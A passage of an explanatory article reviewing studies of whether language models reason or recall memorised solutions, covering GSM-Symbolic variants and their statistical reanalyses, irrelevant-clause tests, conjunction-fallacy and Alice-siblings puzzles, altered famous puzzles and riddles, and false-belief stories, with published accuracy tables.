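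GSM-NoOp (for "no operation") adds a clause that should not change the answer. In the published example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The smaller kiwis still count, so the total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five smaller ones and answered 185.

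### The 2024 results

The table gives accuracy, in per cent, for five of the 25 models, all of them now old.

| Model | Original 100 | New names and numbers | P1 | P2 | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 92.0 | 88.3 | 80.7 | 63.4 | 30.0 |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 63.4 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
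| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 53.8 | 28.3 | 18.6 |

New names and numbers made almost no difference to GPT-4o's score. Of the 25 models, 22 scored lower on the variants than on the originals, mostly by less than eight points. Scores also varied between the 50 test sets, and Gemma 2 9B's best and worst scores were more than 12 points apart. Changing only the names affected scores less than changing only the numbers.

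Extra conditions sharply lowered the smaller models' accuracy, and the irrelevant clause lowered every model's. With that clause added, GPT-4o fell from 94.9% to 63.1%. Even o1-preview, an early reasoning model, lost 15 points.

Mirzadeh and colleagues took these results as evidence of pattern matching, in which a model reproduces the steps that solved similar problems in its training data. This would explain why scores vary when only the names and numbers change, why accuracy falls faster and faster as problems get longer, and why models turn an irrelevant clause into an operation, for example by treating any mention of a discount as a multiplication. They suggested that contamination may also have contributed to the higher scores on the original problems.

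### How much of the drop is chance

*Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025) points out that chance is enough to explain the variation between test sets. If a model answers each question correctly with probability *p*, its score on 100 questions has a standard deviation of √(100*p*(1 − *p*)) points. For GPT-4o, with *p* = 0.949, that is 2.2 points, and the actual figure was 1.9. For Gemma 2 9B it is 4.1, and the actual figure was 3.0. Both models' scores therefore varied less than expected from chance alone. The formula also explains why scores vary more on harder problems, since *p*(1 − *p*) grows as *p* falls towards 0.5.

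The drop from the originals to the variants is harder to judge, because it depends on a single score from only 100 original questions. Phi-3.5-mini got 88 of them right. The 95% confidence interval for that score is about 80% to 93%, which includes the model's score of 82.1% on the variants. Mirzadeh and colleagues treated the score on the originals as exact and so found a significant difference for nearly every model. An analysis in ICLR Blogposts that allowed for uncertainty in both scores found that three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the variants and one did significantly better.

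Two of those four results probably come from mistakes in the published scores. Gemma-7B appeared to fall from 50.0% to 25.6%, and Llama 3 8B to rise from 61.0% to 74.6%. However, each model's score and standard deviation on the variants are identical to those of the version trained further to follow instructions. When Długosz and colleagues reran the test, Gemma-7B hardly changed (48.0% to 47.7%) and Llama 3 8B fell (55.0% to 47.4%).

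This second run covered 20 of the open-weight models and recorded which questions each one got right. These per-question results matter because the 50 variants of a template are not independent. A model that can't handle percentages will probably fail every variant of a percentage problem. On 56% of the templates, Gemma 2 27B got the original and all 50 variants right, or got them all wrong. Fifty answers that always agree carry no more information about a model's average than one answer. If the correlation between answers within a template were 0.5, 5,000 answers would carry only as much information as about 196 independent ones.

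Długosz and colleagues dealt with this by using a generalised linear mixed model, a form of regression that here gives each template its own level of difficulty:

*ln(pᵢⱼ / (1 − pᵢⱼ)) = β₀ + β₁ · Variantᵢⱼ + uᵢ*

Here *pᵢⱼ* is the probability that the language model answers question *j* from template *i* correctly, and *pᵢⱼ / (1 − pᵢⱼ)* is the odds of a correct answer. *Variantᵢⱼ* is 0 for an original question and 1 for a new version. *uᵢ* is high for easy templates and low for hard ones, and the regression assumes that it is normally distributed around zero. *β₀* sets the general level, and *β₁* measures the effect of the new names and numbers.

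Raising *e* to the power *β₁* gives an odds ratio, the factor by which the odds change. This ratio was 0.23 for Microsoft's phi-2. If phi-2 has an 80% chance of solving an original problem, its odds are 4 to 1. Multiplying 4 by 0.23 gives odds of 0.92, or about a 48% chance of solving a new version.

To measure the uncertainty, Długosz and colleagues resampled the templates 2,000 times, keeping all the questions from a template together, and refitted the regression each time. Eight of the 20 models did significantly worse at the 0.05 level, and none did significantly better.

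With 20 tests, about one false positive is likely even if nothing has really changed. The Holm–Bonferroni correction allows for this by multiplying the smallest *p*-value by 20, the next smallest by 19, and so on. After the correction, only phi-2 still showed a significant change, from 60.0% to 39.7%. The next smallest *p*-value, 0.013 for Phi-3.5-mini, rose to 0.25.

New numbers may still have affected the rest. Nineteen of the 20 models scored lower on the variants, and the average loss was 5.3 points. The results are not independent, because the models answered the same questions and several belong to the same families, but such a lopsided result still suggests a small general decline. A comparison of seven less closely related models in ICLR Blogposts supported much the same conclusion. The *p*-value was 0.047 with the largest model from each family and 0.078 with the smallest.

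Mirzadeh and colleagues have since replied that this kind of analysis rests on a different idea of reasoning. They argue that a true reasoner that solves a problem should still solve it when only the names change, so any inconsistency counts against it. They accept that the drops are not significant under their critics' assumptions. Consistency is worth measuring, and Gemma 2 9B did fail renamed versions of problems it had solved. But ordinary rewording also changes models' answers, so these failures show that the model was unreliable but not whether it was copying solutions from its training data.

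### Larger numbers

The small general decline could come from contamination or from harder sums. In the toy template, the total ranges from 100 to 500 and the answer from 85 to 200, which excludes the original values of 62 and 14. ICLR Blogposts measured how accurately two small models add numbers of different lengths, and used the results to estimate how often each would get all three sums in the toy problem right. For Phi-3.5-mini, the estimate was 82.1% with the template's ranges and 86.6% with ranges closer to the original values. This 4.5-point gap is most of the 5.9 points the model lost on the whole test. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the gap was only 0.8 points.

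The shift extends beyond one template. Długosz and colleagues compared all the integers in the original questions with those in the variants using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The gap was 0.12, meaning that at some cut-off, the share of integers below it is 12 percentage points higher in the originals than in the variants. Mirzadeh and colleagues had counted the digits in the answers and intermediate results, and reported that the numbers had not grown much overall.

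To find out how much this matters, Długosz and colleagues gave each question a score for the size of its numbers, by adding up the base-10 logarithms of its integers. The original toy problem, with 62, 31, 8 and 9, scores 5.1. The variant with 238, 71, 47 and 30 scores 7.4. They then added this score, *γᵢⱼ*, to the regression:

*ln(pᵢⱼ / (1 − pᵢⱼ)) = β₀ + β₁ · Variantᵢⱼ + β₂ · γᵢⱼ + uᵢ*

For phi-2, each extra unit of *γ* multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 0.76, so the toy variant's larger numbers alone would cut the odds by almost half.

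When number size was added to the regression, the drop was no longer significant for four of the eight models. This doesn't by itself show that number size explains the drop, because an effect can lose significance without getting much smaller. For Phi-3.5-mini, the odds ratio for the new versions rose from 0.33 to 0.59, so number size seems to explain a good part of the drop. For Gemma-2B, it rose only from 0.42 to 0.49, and the result lost significance mainly because it was already near the threshold.

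Mirzadeh and colleagues also checked the equations in Gemma 2 9B Instruct's written solutions and found that 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the variants. In a problem with four calculations, that difference lowers the chance of getting all four right by about two percentage points. The model's score fell by 7.9 points in the 2024 test and 3.4 in the second run, so arithmetic errors could account for less than a third of the first drop and more than half of the second.

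Arithmetic errors can't account for the model's trouble with extra conditions. On P2, 97.1% of its equations were correct. At that rate, it would get every calculation right in about 84% of problems, even if each problem needed six, but it scored only 41.8%. Something other than arithmetic therefore went wrong in most of the problems it got wrong. The low score is not specific evidence of pattern matching, though, because longer problems are harder for people too.

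### Four other ways to ask

Długosz and colleagues then gave the eight affected models the same questions in four other formats. The first reworded the worked examples in the prompt, and the second also set out the given quantities and the target under headings. The other two, one with headings and one without, asked for a short Python program. A computer ran the program to get the answer, so the model had to set up the problem but not do the arithmetic.

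The table shows the percentage accuracy of four of the eight models, first on the originals and then on the variants. All four are base models, so Gemma 2 9B here is not the Instruct version.

| Model | Standard | Reworded | With headings | Program | Program with headings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-2 | 60.0 → 39.7 | 45.0 → 37.0 | 63.0 → 46.0 | 63.0 → 66.6 | 66.0 → 63.8 |
| Gemma-2B | 19.0 → 12.0 | 21.0 → 10.9 | 12.0 → 14.5 | 14.0 → 13.4 | 16.0 → 13.4 |
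| Gemma 2 9B | 69.0 → 61.1 | 67.0 → 61.5 | 72.0 → 71.2 | 68.0 → 65.8 | 68.0 → 67.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 55.0 → 47.4 | 21.0 → 16.6 | 16.0 → 13.2 | 48.0 → 55.1 | 49.0 → 49.9 |

The result for phi-2 is the most informative, because its drop was the largest and the only one that remained after the correction. When it wrote programs, its accuracy on the variants rose from 39.7% to about 65%, and the drop disappeared. It could set up the new problems about as well as the old ones, and struggled mainly with the arithmetic. A model that could only reproduce memorised solutions should have had trouble with both the setup and the arithmetic.

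For five of the eight models, including Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B, the drop was not significant in any of the four new formats. The headings removed Gemma-2B's drop, so Długosz and colleagues think it loses track of which number belongs to which object. But the headings also lowered its score on the originals from 21% to 12%, so this evidence is weak. Llama 3 8B often returned an empty reply in the first two formats, which makes its small drops there hard to interpret. For Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral, a model specially trained in maths, the researchers found no explanation except patterns learned in training.

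The drops also disappeared partly because of a selection effect. Długosz and colleagues picked these eight models because their first results were significant, and results picked for being large tend to shrink in a second test.

### Newer ways to make variants

*GSM-SEM* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026) changed the story in each problem but kept the numbers. For example, a problem about a spreading infection became one about a spreading rumour, with the same calculation and answer. Harder arithmetic therefore cannot explain a lower score on the new versions. Language models wrote these versions, and human reviewers checked every one. The tests covered 14 model configurations, including GPT-5.1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

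The average loss was 4.0 points in the main results, but this figure depends heavily on a filter that discards many of the questions three other models all answered correctly, treating them as too easy. The average loss was 2.3 points with no filter and 12.0 with the strictest setting, which discards every such question. Removing easy questions from the new set but not the original one is bound to lower the score on the new set, so the unfiltered figure is the fairest. The models lost 1.2 points on simple paraphrases of the same problems, so a new story lowered scores by only about a point more than new wording did.

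The same models lost an average of 2.4 points on ordinary GSM-Symbolic questions. GPT-5.1, at medium reasoning effort, lost the most, at 5.2 points. Some of this loss comes from flawed questions. In one variant, the task is to work out what Andre will earn by selling six cod by weight, but the text gives the weights of only the first, second and last fish. The problem has no answer, so a model that pointed this out would be marked wrong.

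Singh and colleagues also found more direct signs of memory. One original problem combines 9 litres of a peach drink that is four-sixths water with 20 litres of a grape drink that is two-fifths water, which makes 14 litres of water. A faulty rewrite described the peach drink as 60% water, which changed the right answer to 13.4 litres. In cases like this, models sometimes still gave the original answer. This is much stronger evidence of recall than a fall in the average score, because calculating from the new numbers would not produce the old answer.

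Random sampling can also miss the variants that are hardest for a given model. Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *LPDS*, searched each template for these variants. Their program starts with one variant, changes one name or number at a time, keeps the 16 hardest results and repeats this 15 times. It rates difficulty by how much the model's solution differs from its correct solutions to other variants of the template. The main version of this score uses the model's activations, so it is not black-box. But a simpler score, which only counts the edits needed to turn one solution into another, predicted the errors of Llama 3.1 8B almost as well (0.78 against 0.80, where 0.5 is chance).

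Llama 3.2 3B scored 17.6% below its original result on the variants that the search explored, and 9.7% below it on random variants. The much larger Qwen 2.5 72B dropped 9.0% on the explored variants and 2.2% on random ones. Llama 3.1 70B lost only 2.3% even with the search. A good average can therefore hide a group of variants that a model regularly fails. The search does not show why these variants are hard. Models made simple arithmetic mistakes on many of the moderately difficult ones, so the search may partly be finding awkward numbers.

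Mondorf and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B on its hardest variants, which raised its accuracy on templates left out of training from 69.3% to 83.0%. Mirzadeh and colleagues had found that training Phi-3.5-mini on P1 problems did not help with P2, and so doubted that more training data would improve reasoning. The newer result is evidence that training can at least make a model more reliable on problems of similar length.

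### Irrelevant clauses and the presumption of relevance

The drop on GSM-NoOp is far too large to be due to chance, and ICLR Blogposts found it significant for every model. The dispute is over whether the added clauses are irrelevant.

In ordinary conversation, people presume that a speaker mentions a fact for a reason. The philosopher Paul Grice made relevance one of the basic rules of cooperative talk. If someone says that 20 people are coming to dinner but three have already eaten, the host will probably cook for 17. Similarly, a reader who is told that five kiwis are small may decide that those five are not supposed to count, which makes 185 a sensible guess at what the questioner wants. Calling that answer a reasoning failure depends on the school maths rule that small kiwis count like any others, which the prompt never states.

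Another GSM-NoOp question lists school supplies that cost $291 in total and asks for Liam's bill today. It adds that everything was 10% cheaper a year earlier, before inflation. o1-preview subtracted 10% and answered $261.90. The presumption of relevance may explain why it used the figure, but the question asks for today's price, so the answer is wrong on any reading.

A replication in March 2026 tried to separate the ambiguous clauses from the irrelevant ones. Apple had not released GSM-NoOp, so the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write a new clause for each of 1,000 GSM-Symbolic questions. After they removed malformed ones, 945 remained. GPT-5.5 then labelled each clause as irrelevant, ambiguous or relevant, and labelled only 117 as irrelevant.

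The accepted clauses included a discount on orders of 50 or more anchors, in a question about a smaller order, and unpaid days off in a month that the question did not cover. The rejected clauses included a second price for the same item, from a sale the month before, and a statement that three of a basketball player's baskets were worth two points instead of three, which could change the total.

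On the full set of 945, the drop was almost the same as in 2024. On the 117 irrelevant clauses, GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 lost between 0 and 2 points, and no loss was distinguishable from zero. This suggests that GPT-4o was not turning every stray number into an operation, because the irrelevant clauses should then have misled it too.

The filtered set is small, but large enough to rule out a loss of 30 points. Two points on 117 questions is only two or three wrong answers, so a true loss of five or six points would be compatible with the result.

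The choice of clauses is a bigger concern. Claude Opus also judged them, and it would have kept 36% where GPT-5.5 kept 12%. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The losses were close to zero with either model's selection, which is reassuring. But both judges are language models, and they may have labelled as ambiguous the clauses that tend to mislead such models. That would make the loss look too small, whereas the filter in GSM-SEM makes it look too large. The new clauses may also differ from Apple's, and nobody outside Apple can check how many of the originals were ambiguous.

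An experiment from the 2024 paper suggests that ambiguity does not fully explain small models' errors. Mirzadeh and colleagues put eight solved GSM-NoOp problems in the prompt, each with a solution that ignored the extra clause. If the models had failed only because they didn't know what the questioner wanted, these examples should have helped. But Llama 3 8B did no better with them, and Phi-3 did slightly worse. ICLR Blogposts proposes a simpler version of this test, telling the model that some of the information may be irrelevant.

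More recent small models are still easily distracted. In *†DAGGER*, Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Kar (2026) added irrelevant facts to school maths problems in Bangla. These were numbers for other people or places, other properties of the same objects, or events that never took place or were later reversed. Checks by GPT-4.1 and a native speaker with mathematical training confirmed that the answers had not changed.

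On one of the two problem sets, the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 3B fell from 53.7% to 13.0%, and that of Qwen3 8B, a reasoning model, fell from 81.1% to 66.9%. On the other set, Qwen3 8B fell from 88.0% to 70.5%. The altered problems contained 2.7 irrelevant facts on average, which made the test harder than adding a single clause. The reviewers also checked only that the answer was the same, so a reader might still have presumed that some of the facts mattered. That is a weak explanation for the many errors caused by events that the text itself describes as cancelled.

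These results suggest a real weakness in small models and a much smaller one, if any, in strong models. Golsefid's graded tests with irrelevant sentences showed a similar divide. The newest model tested with irrelevant clauses in these experiments is Claude Opus 4.6, which has since had several successors. Researchers could test current models better by first showing the clauses to people and keeping only those that nearly everyone ignores.

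## Famous puzzles reworded or altered

Contamination is especially likely with famous puzzles, because the puzzle and its solution appear together on many websites. A correct answer to one is therefore weak evidence of reasoning. Testers have two ways round this. They can keep the logic and change the wording, or keep most of the wording and change the logic so that a different answer becomes correct. Recall and reasoning predict different results in each case:

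| Change | If the model recalls the answer | If the model reasons |
|---|---|---|
| New wording, same logic | Accuracy falls, because the model no longer recognises the puzzle | Accuracy stays the same |
| Similar wording, new logic | The model gives the old answer | The model gives the new answer |

Changing a puzzle's logic is usually more revealing than rewording it, because it can expose an answer that is correct only for the original, as the altered peach drink problem did. Neither test can detect a model that remembers the method instead of the answer, since it would handle both changes correctly, much like a student who has learned how to solve a type of problem.

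### The Linda problem

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published one of the most famous of these puzzles in 1983. Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student, and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. Is it more probable that she is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement?

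The first option must be at least as probable as the second. Let *T* mean that Linda is a bank teller and *F* that she is an active feminist. Then:

*P(T and F) = P(T) × P(F given T)*

No probability is greater than 1, so multiplying *P(T)* by *P(F given T)* can't make it larger. Suppose there is a 0.05 chance that Linda is a bank teller and, if she is, a 0.9 chance that she is also a feminist. The chance that she is both is 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045, which is less than 0.05. Even if every bank teller were a feminist, the two options would only be equally probable. The conjunction rule is that two things together can't be more probable than either one alone, and breaking it is the conjunction fallacy.

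In the original experiments, participants, even those with statistical training, overwhelmingly broke the conjunction rule by ranking the conjunction above the single event, according to *What's the Problem, Linda?* (Alvarez Colmenares, 2023). Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people judge probability by resemblance, and Linda resembles a feminist much more than she resembles a bank teller.

Some psychologists think that many participants took "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, because it appeared next to "bank teller and active in the feminist movement". On that reading, the first option has a probability of only 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, and the second is more probable. As with the small kiwis, whether the answer is an error depends partly on how the reader interprets the question.

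### Changing names and other details

Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *A Peek into Token Bias*, used new conjunction problems to test whether models that solved the original problem understood the conjunction rule. They built the problems from short stories, news reports, lists of symptoms and facts about celebrities, and tested nine models, all now old. They say a model has token bias if changing words that don't affect the logic shifts its answers in a predictable direction. They compared matched pairs of problems using McNemar's test.

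One experiment changed the second half of the conjunction. For example, Kai is described as a community leader who is passionate about his cultural heritage. The longer option says that he works in law enforcement and takes part in cultural preservation organisations, while the altered version replaces the second activity with learning to play the ukulele. The conjunction rule applies equally to both versions, but the ukulele doesn't fit Kai's description as well.

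With no worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o got 360 of 400 problems wrong in the first form and right in the second. It did the reverse on only 5. It was therefore wrong at least 90% of the time when the extra detail fitted the description. This error seems very similar to the human one, and recalling the solution to the Linda problem did not prevent it. But when the prompt included three solved problems, GPT-4o's accuracy was close to 100% and only one answer changed. Evidently it could apply the rule to new cases once the prompt made clear that it should.

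In another experiment, each prompt contained one solved problem, either the original about Linda or a new one about an environmentalist called Bob, followed by one of 500 test questions. The table shows how many questions each model got right with one example but not the other, when it answered without a chain of thought.

| Model | Right only after Linda | Right only after Bob | Difference in accuracy (points) |
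|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 286 | 18 | 53.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 253 | 18 | 47.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 110 | 13 | 19.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 157 | 73 | 16.8 |
| GPT-4o | 14 | 18 | −0.8 |

Jiang and colleagues concluded that the models had a strong bias towards the name "Linda". The experiment can't establish that, because the Bob problem differs in much more than the name. It has a new biography, asks which option is "more possible" instead of "more probable", and lists the correct option second instead of first.

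The order of the answer options could matter a great deal. As Jiang and colleagues describe them, four of the five kinds of test question put the correct answer first, as the Linda example does. Unless the researchers shuffled the options afterwards, a model that merely copied the position of the example's answer would do well after the Linda example and badly after the Bob one. Changing only the name from "Linda" to "Bob" would have made the two examples a proper minimal pair.

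The evidence on celebrity names is weaker than the paper suggests. Jiang and colleagues replaced names such as Taylor Swift with ordinary ones such as Lauren, and expected accuracy to rise because knowledge about the celebrity would no longer distract the model. The main text reports a significant effect in every case, but the full results show one in only 19 of 54 combinations of model and prompt. Most of the other differences were in the expected direction, but each comparison used only 100 problems.

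They also tested a false argument from Kahneman's work: all roses are flowers, some flowers fade quickly, therefore some roses fade quickly. The conclusion doesn't follow, because the flowers that fade quickly might not include any roses. Replacing "all" and "some" with equivalent wording made several models more likely to accept such arguments. When told to think step by step, GPT-4 Turbo got 60 of 200 right only in the classic wording and 3 right only in the new one, as we would expect if it were recalling a familiar pattern. Claude 3 Sonnet showed the opposite, with 1 right only in the classic wording and 20 right only in the new one.

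Attributing the premises to respected sources, such as Bloomberg and MIT, also had opposite effects on different models. Without worked examples, adding the names changed GPT-4o's answers from right to wrong on 63 arguments and from wrong to right on 2. Claude 3 Sonnet's answers changed from wrong to right on 49 arguments and never from right to wrong. Undue trust in famous institutions might explain GPT-4o's result, but it can't explain Claude 3 Sonnet's improvement.

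These experiments show that irrelevant details strongly affected the models of 2024, but they are much less successful at showing why. The models did better when the prompt named the fallacy or explained how to avoid it. Jiang and colleagues also count this against the models, but hints also help people who can reason.

### Later retests of the conjunction fallacy

*Meaningless is better* (Chadimová, Jurášek and Kliegr, 2024) used a version of the Linda problem that other researchers had written to avoid the familiar text. In this version, a woman with long hair and a colourful coat sits reading in the corner of a café, and the question is whether she is more likely to be an artist or an artist who likes to read. The prompt included an instruction to answer without justification. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B each answered "an artist who likes to read" all 20 times. Google's Gemini gave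 that answer once and gave no choice in its other 19 replies, so none of the 80 replies was correct.

This is a hard version of the test because someone reading in a café very probably likes to read. If that were certain, the two options would be equally probable and neither answer would be a serious mistake. The conjunction still can't be more probable, so consistently preferring it is an error, but a smaller one than in the Linda problem.

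Chadimová and colleagues then replaced the descriptive words with meaningless codes, so the woman became "X" and her occupation "b321". The models gave 13 correct answers out of 40 when the prompt included neutral explanations of the codes, such as "type of occupation", and 14 when it did not. Both results are much better than none out of 80, but worse than guessing between two options.

The totals also obscure opposite results for GPT-4 and Gemini. GPT-4 was right 10 times out of 10 with the explanations and once without them, while Gemini was right 0 times with them and 10 times without. Hiding the stereotype removed one source of error, but the answers still depended on details of the wording. In a further experiment, models that wrote a chain of thought also showed less bias.

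*From General Reasoning to Domain Expertise* (2025) found that older models, including ChatGPT-4 and Mistral, often chose the conjunction and could change their answers when asked the same question again. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) tested other probability puzzles with counterintuitive answers and found that models did better with reasoning switched on than without a chain of thought. But some correct answers seemed to depend on familiar wording, and misleading suggestions lowered the accuracy even of models that had done well without them.

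### Alice's brothers and sisters

Models also have trouble with rewording in questions that aren't about probability. *Alice in Wonderland* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2024) uses a much simpler problem, which asks how many sisters Alice's brother has if Alice has *N* brothers and *M* sisters. The answer is *M* + 1, regardless of *N*, because his sisters are Alice's *M* sisters and Alice herself.

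The four main variations use small numbers. In variation 3, Alice has four sisters and one brother, so the answer is 5. In variation 4, she has four brothers and one sister, so the answer is 2. GPT-4 was almost always wrong on variation 3 and almost always right on variation 4, whether the prompt asked it to think carefully or to give only the final number. Averaged over all the variations and prompts, GPT-4o was right about 65% of the time and Claude 3 Opus 43%. Many other models scored below 20%, and some never gave a correct answer.

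Chance explained the variation between GSM-Symbolic's test sets, but it can't explain these results. Nezhurina and colleagues ran each variation 60 times on GPT-4, so chance gives each score a standard deviation of at most about 6.5 points, far less than the difference between nearly 0% and nearly 100%.

The researchers also tested the separate steps with control questions, which asked how many siblings Alice has, how many brothers her sister has, and how many girls there are in total. Most models answered each of these correctly nearly every time, including models that had failed every version of the main question. So they could add the numbers, follow the family relationships and count Alice as a girl. Their difficulty was in combining these steps from the brother's point of view.

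The wrong answers support this diagnosis. On variation 3, the most common wrong answer was 4, the number of sisters stated in the question, which leaves Alice out. Adding the sentence "Alice is female" raised average accuracy, although the word "she" already made her sex clear. With that sentence added, GPT-4o still did much worse on variations 1 and 3 than on 2 and 4, which it answered correctly nearly every time.

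The variations differ in whether the brothers or the sisters come first, as well as in the numbers. Order alone doesn't explain GPT-4o's results, since it did well on at least one variation with each order. The puzzle's answer is also unclear if Alice's siblings have different parents, so Nezhurina and colleagues wrote a version about male and female friends, specifying that everyone in it was friends with everyone else and had no other friends. Scores on this version fluctuated too.

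Reasoning models did better. A harder problem asks how many cousins Alice has on both sides of the family, given how many nephews and nieces an aunt and an uncle have. OpenAI's o1-preview solved nearly all versions, while GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus scored below 20%. But the smaller o1-mini scored close to zero.

The scores of o1-preview also fluctuated on another problem, about two groups of colleagues with one member in common. It scored below 60% on one variation and above 80% on another, although only a single number had changed. *Detecting Generalization Deficits in Large Language and Reasoning Models* (Nezhurina et al., 2026), the journal version of the study, reports the same overall pattern for reasoning models, including DeepSeek R1, which were clearly better than ordinary models but still fluctuated strongly. These reasoning models are from 2024 and early 2025, so the result may not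 hold for current ones.

The Alice results show that these models had a working method but applied it inconsistently. When the better models were right, their explanations were usually sound too, which recall alone would not explain. But changing the number of sisters from one to four could make the models fail, which would not happen if they reasoned reliably.

### Phantom Recall

Other tests keep most of the famous wording but change the logic. For instance, *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) adds to Linda's description that she is active in the feminist movement, then asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or active in the feminist movement. The description now states the answer, so a model that still chooses "bank teller" is probably answering the famous question instead of the altered one.

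Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, applied this idea to 25 well-known puzzles and wrote 149 altered versions by hand. In one of the originals, three ants start at the corners of a triangle, and each picks a direction at random and walks along the edge. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 equally likely combinations, and the ants avoid each other only if all go clockwise or all go anticlockwise, so the probability of a collision is 1 − 2/8 = 3/4.

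In the altered version, all the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction". They all move the same way, so none can meet head-on, and the probability of a collision is 0. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all answered 3/4 and gave the standard solution to the original puzzle, which counts eight combinations of directions.

The 11 models were close to perfect on the original puzzles. The table shows how human graders scored the six commercial ones on the altered versions.

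| Model | Correct out of 149 | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 89 | 59.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87 | 58.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 81 | 54.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72 | 48.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69 | 46.3 |
| GPT-4o | 44 | 29.5 |

The five open-weight models scored between 22% and 50%. The reasoning model o3 solved 48 puzzles that GPT-4o missed and missed only 3 that GPT-4o solved. This suggests that a long chain of thought helps, though the two models also differ in other ways.

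Mukhopadhyay and colleagues report that the main causes of error were remembered solutions and needlessly elaborate ones. The accuracy figures alone don't show how many errors came from recall. The share of wrong answers that match the original puzzle's answer would measure this more directly.

Some of the marking is also open to dispute. In one altered puzzle, a condemned man must choose between a room of raging fires, a room of trained shooters and a room of lions that haven't eaten for three days. In the well-known version, the lions haven't eaten for three years, so they are dead. The models chose the lions and claimed that they would be dead or harmless after three days. This is good evidence of recall, because the false claim supports the old answer. But the official answer is the room with the fires, on the grounds that they are in a fireplace. Many people would probably disagree with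 that answer, because the text describes the room as "full of fireplace of raging fires".

### Reading the change as a mistake

The wording of the altered ant puzzle is also a problem, because it makes little sense to pick the clockwise direction at random. One model explicitly interpreted the phrase as "randomly pick a direction", and a person who knew the original might well do the same. The model may therefore have noticed the change and treated it as a slip, rather than overlooking it.

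Two results suggest that this doesn't explain all the errors. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues tried a stricter prompt that told models not to use memorised solutions or assume a "standard" interpretation. If the models had only been correcting supposed slips, the stricter prompt should have removed most of the errors. Accuracy rose for all five open-weight models, but only by 5 to 10 points. The best, Qwen 2.5 7B, went from 49.7% to 56.4%. But these are small models and may not follow such instructions well.

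The other result involves a change that is hard to mistake for an error. The Fibonacci puzzle asks how a population of rabbits grows if each pair keeps producing new pairs. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) made the starting pair "permanently infertile", so the population never grows. A model without extended reasoning got this right. A reasoning model's long chain of thought gave it more opportunity to reject the correct answer. It considered the literal meaning, dismissed it as trivial, decided that the rabbits must be only temporarily infertile, and went back to the Fibonacci sequence.

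Testers can reduce the ambiguity by making the altered text natural and complete, so that nothing in it looks like an error. They can also ask the model to restate the question before answering. If it restates the altered version accurately but still gives the original puzzle's answer, it has not misread the question, though it may still have treated the change as a mistake.

### False-belief stories

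The same dispute arose over tests of whether models can work out what people believe. Developmental psychologists give children stories in which a character has a false belief, to see whether the child can separate what the character thinks from what is true. In a typical story, Sam finds a bag she has never seen before. It is full of popcorn but is labelled "chocolate", and she can't see inside. The correct prediction is that she thinks it contains chocolate.

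The psychologist Michal Kosinski reported in early 2023 that recent GPT models solved most stories of this kind, and suggested that the ability to track beliefs might have emerged as a by-product of language training. Tomer Ullman responded within weeks in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*. In one version, the bag is transparent, so Sam can see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still predicted that she would think the bag was full of chocolate. In another, Sam can't read, so she can't learn anything from the label, but GPT-3.5 again predicted that she would think the bag held chocolate.

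We would expect these errors from recall, because the model gave the standard story's answer even though the reason for it was gone. They don't show that GPT-3.5 could never track a belief, since it may have given too little weight to the bag being transparent, or failed to infer that Sam could see inside. Ullman argued that failures on such simple changes should still count for more than a good average on the standard stories.

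Kosinski later used a stricter design that took account of much of this criticism. Each false-belief story came with three closely matched versions in which the character's belief was true, and with reversed versions of all four. A model earned a point only if it solved all eight, so a model that always gave the false-belief answer would score zero. GPT-4 solved 75% of these sets, about as many as six-year-old children had in earlier studies, while GPT-3.5 solved 20%. The earlier failures were real, but even in 2023 they did not apply to every model.

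### Riddles with the trick removed

The most informative recent study, *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026), compares current-generation models with people. The researchers took 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because Sunday is his horse's name. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, so there is nothing to explain.

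They gave each of the 60 questions to nine models ten times, with extended reasoning off. They also gave 100 people three original and three altered riddles each. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, marked the models' replies, and its marks closely matched a human marker's on a sample of 240. Any logically valid answer counted as correct, so an answer that the horse was called Sunday could still pass, provided that the cowboy left on a Monday.

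To measure memorisation, the researchers gave each model the first 40% of each original riddle's words and asked it to continue the text exactly. The last column of the table shows the share of riddles each model completed almost word for word.

| | Original riddles (% correct) | Altered riddles (% correct) | Completed from memory (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7 | 34.6 | 43 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0 | 86.0 | 43 |
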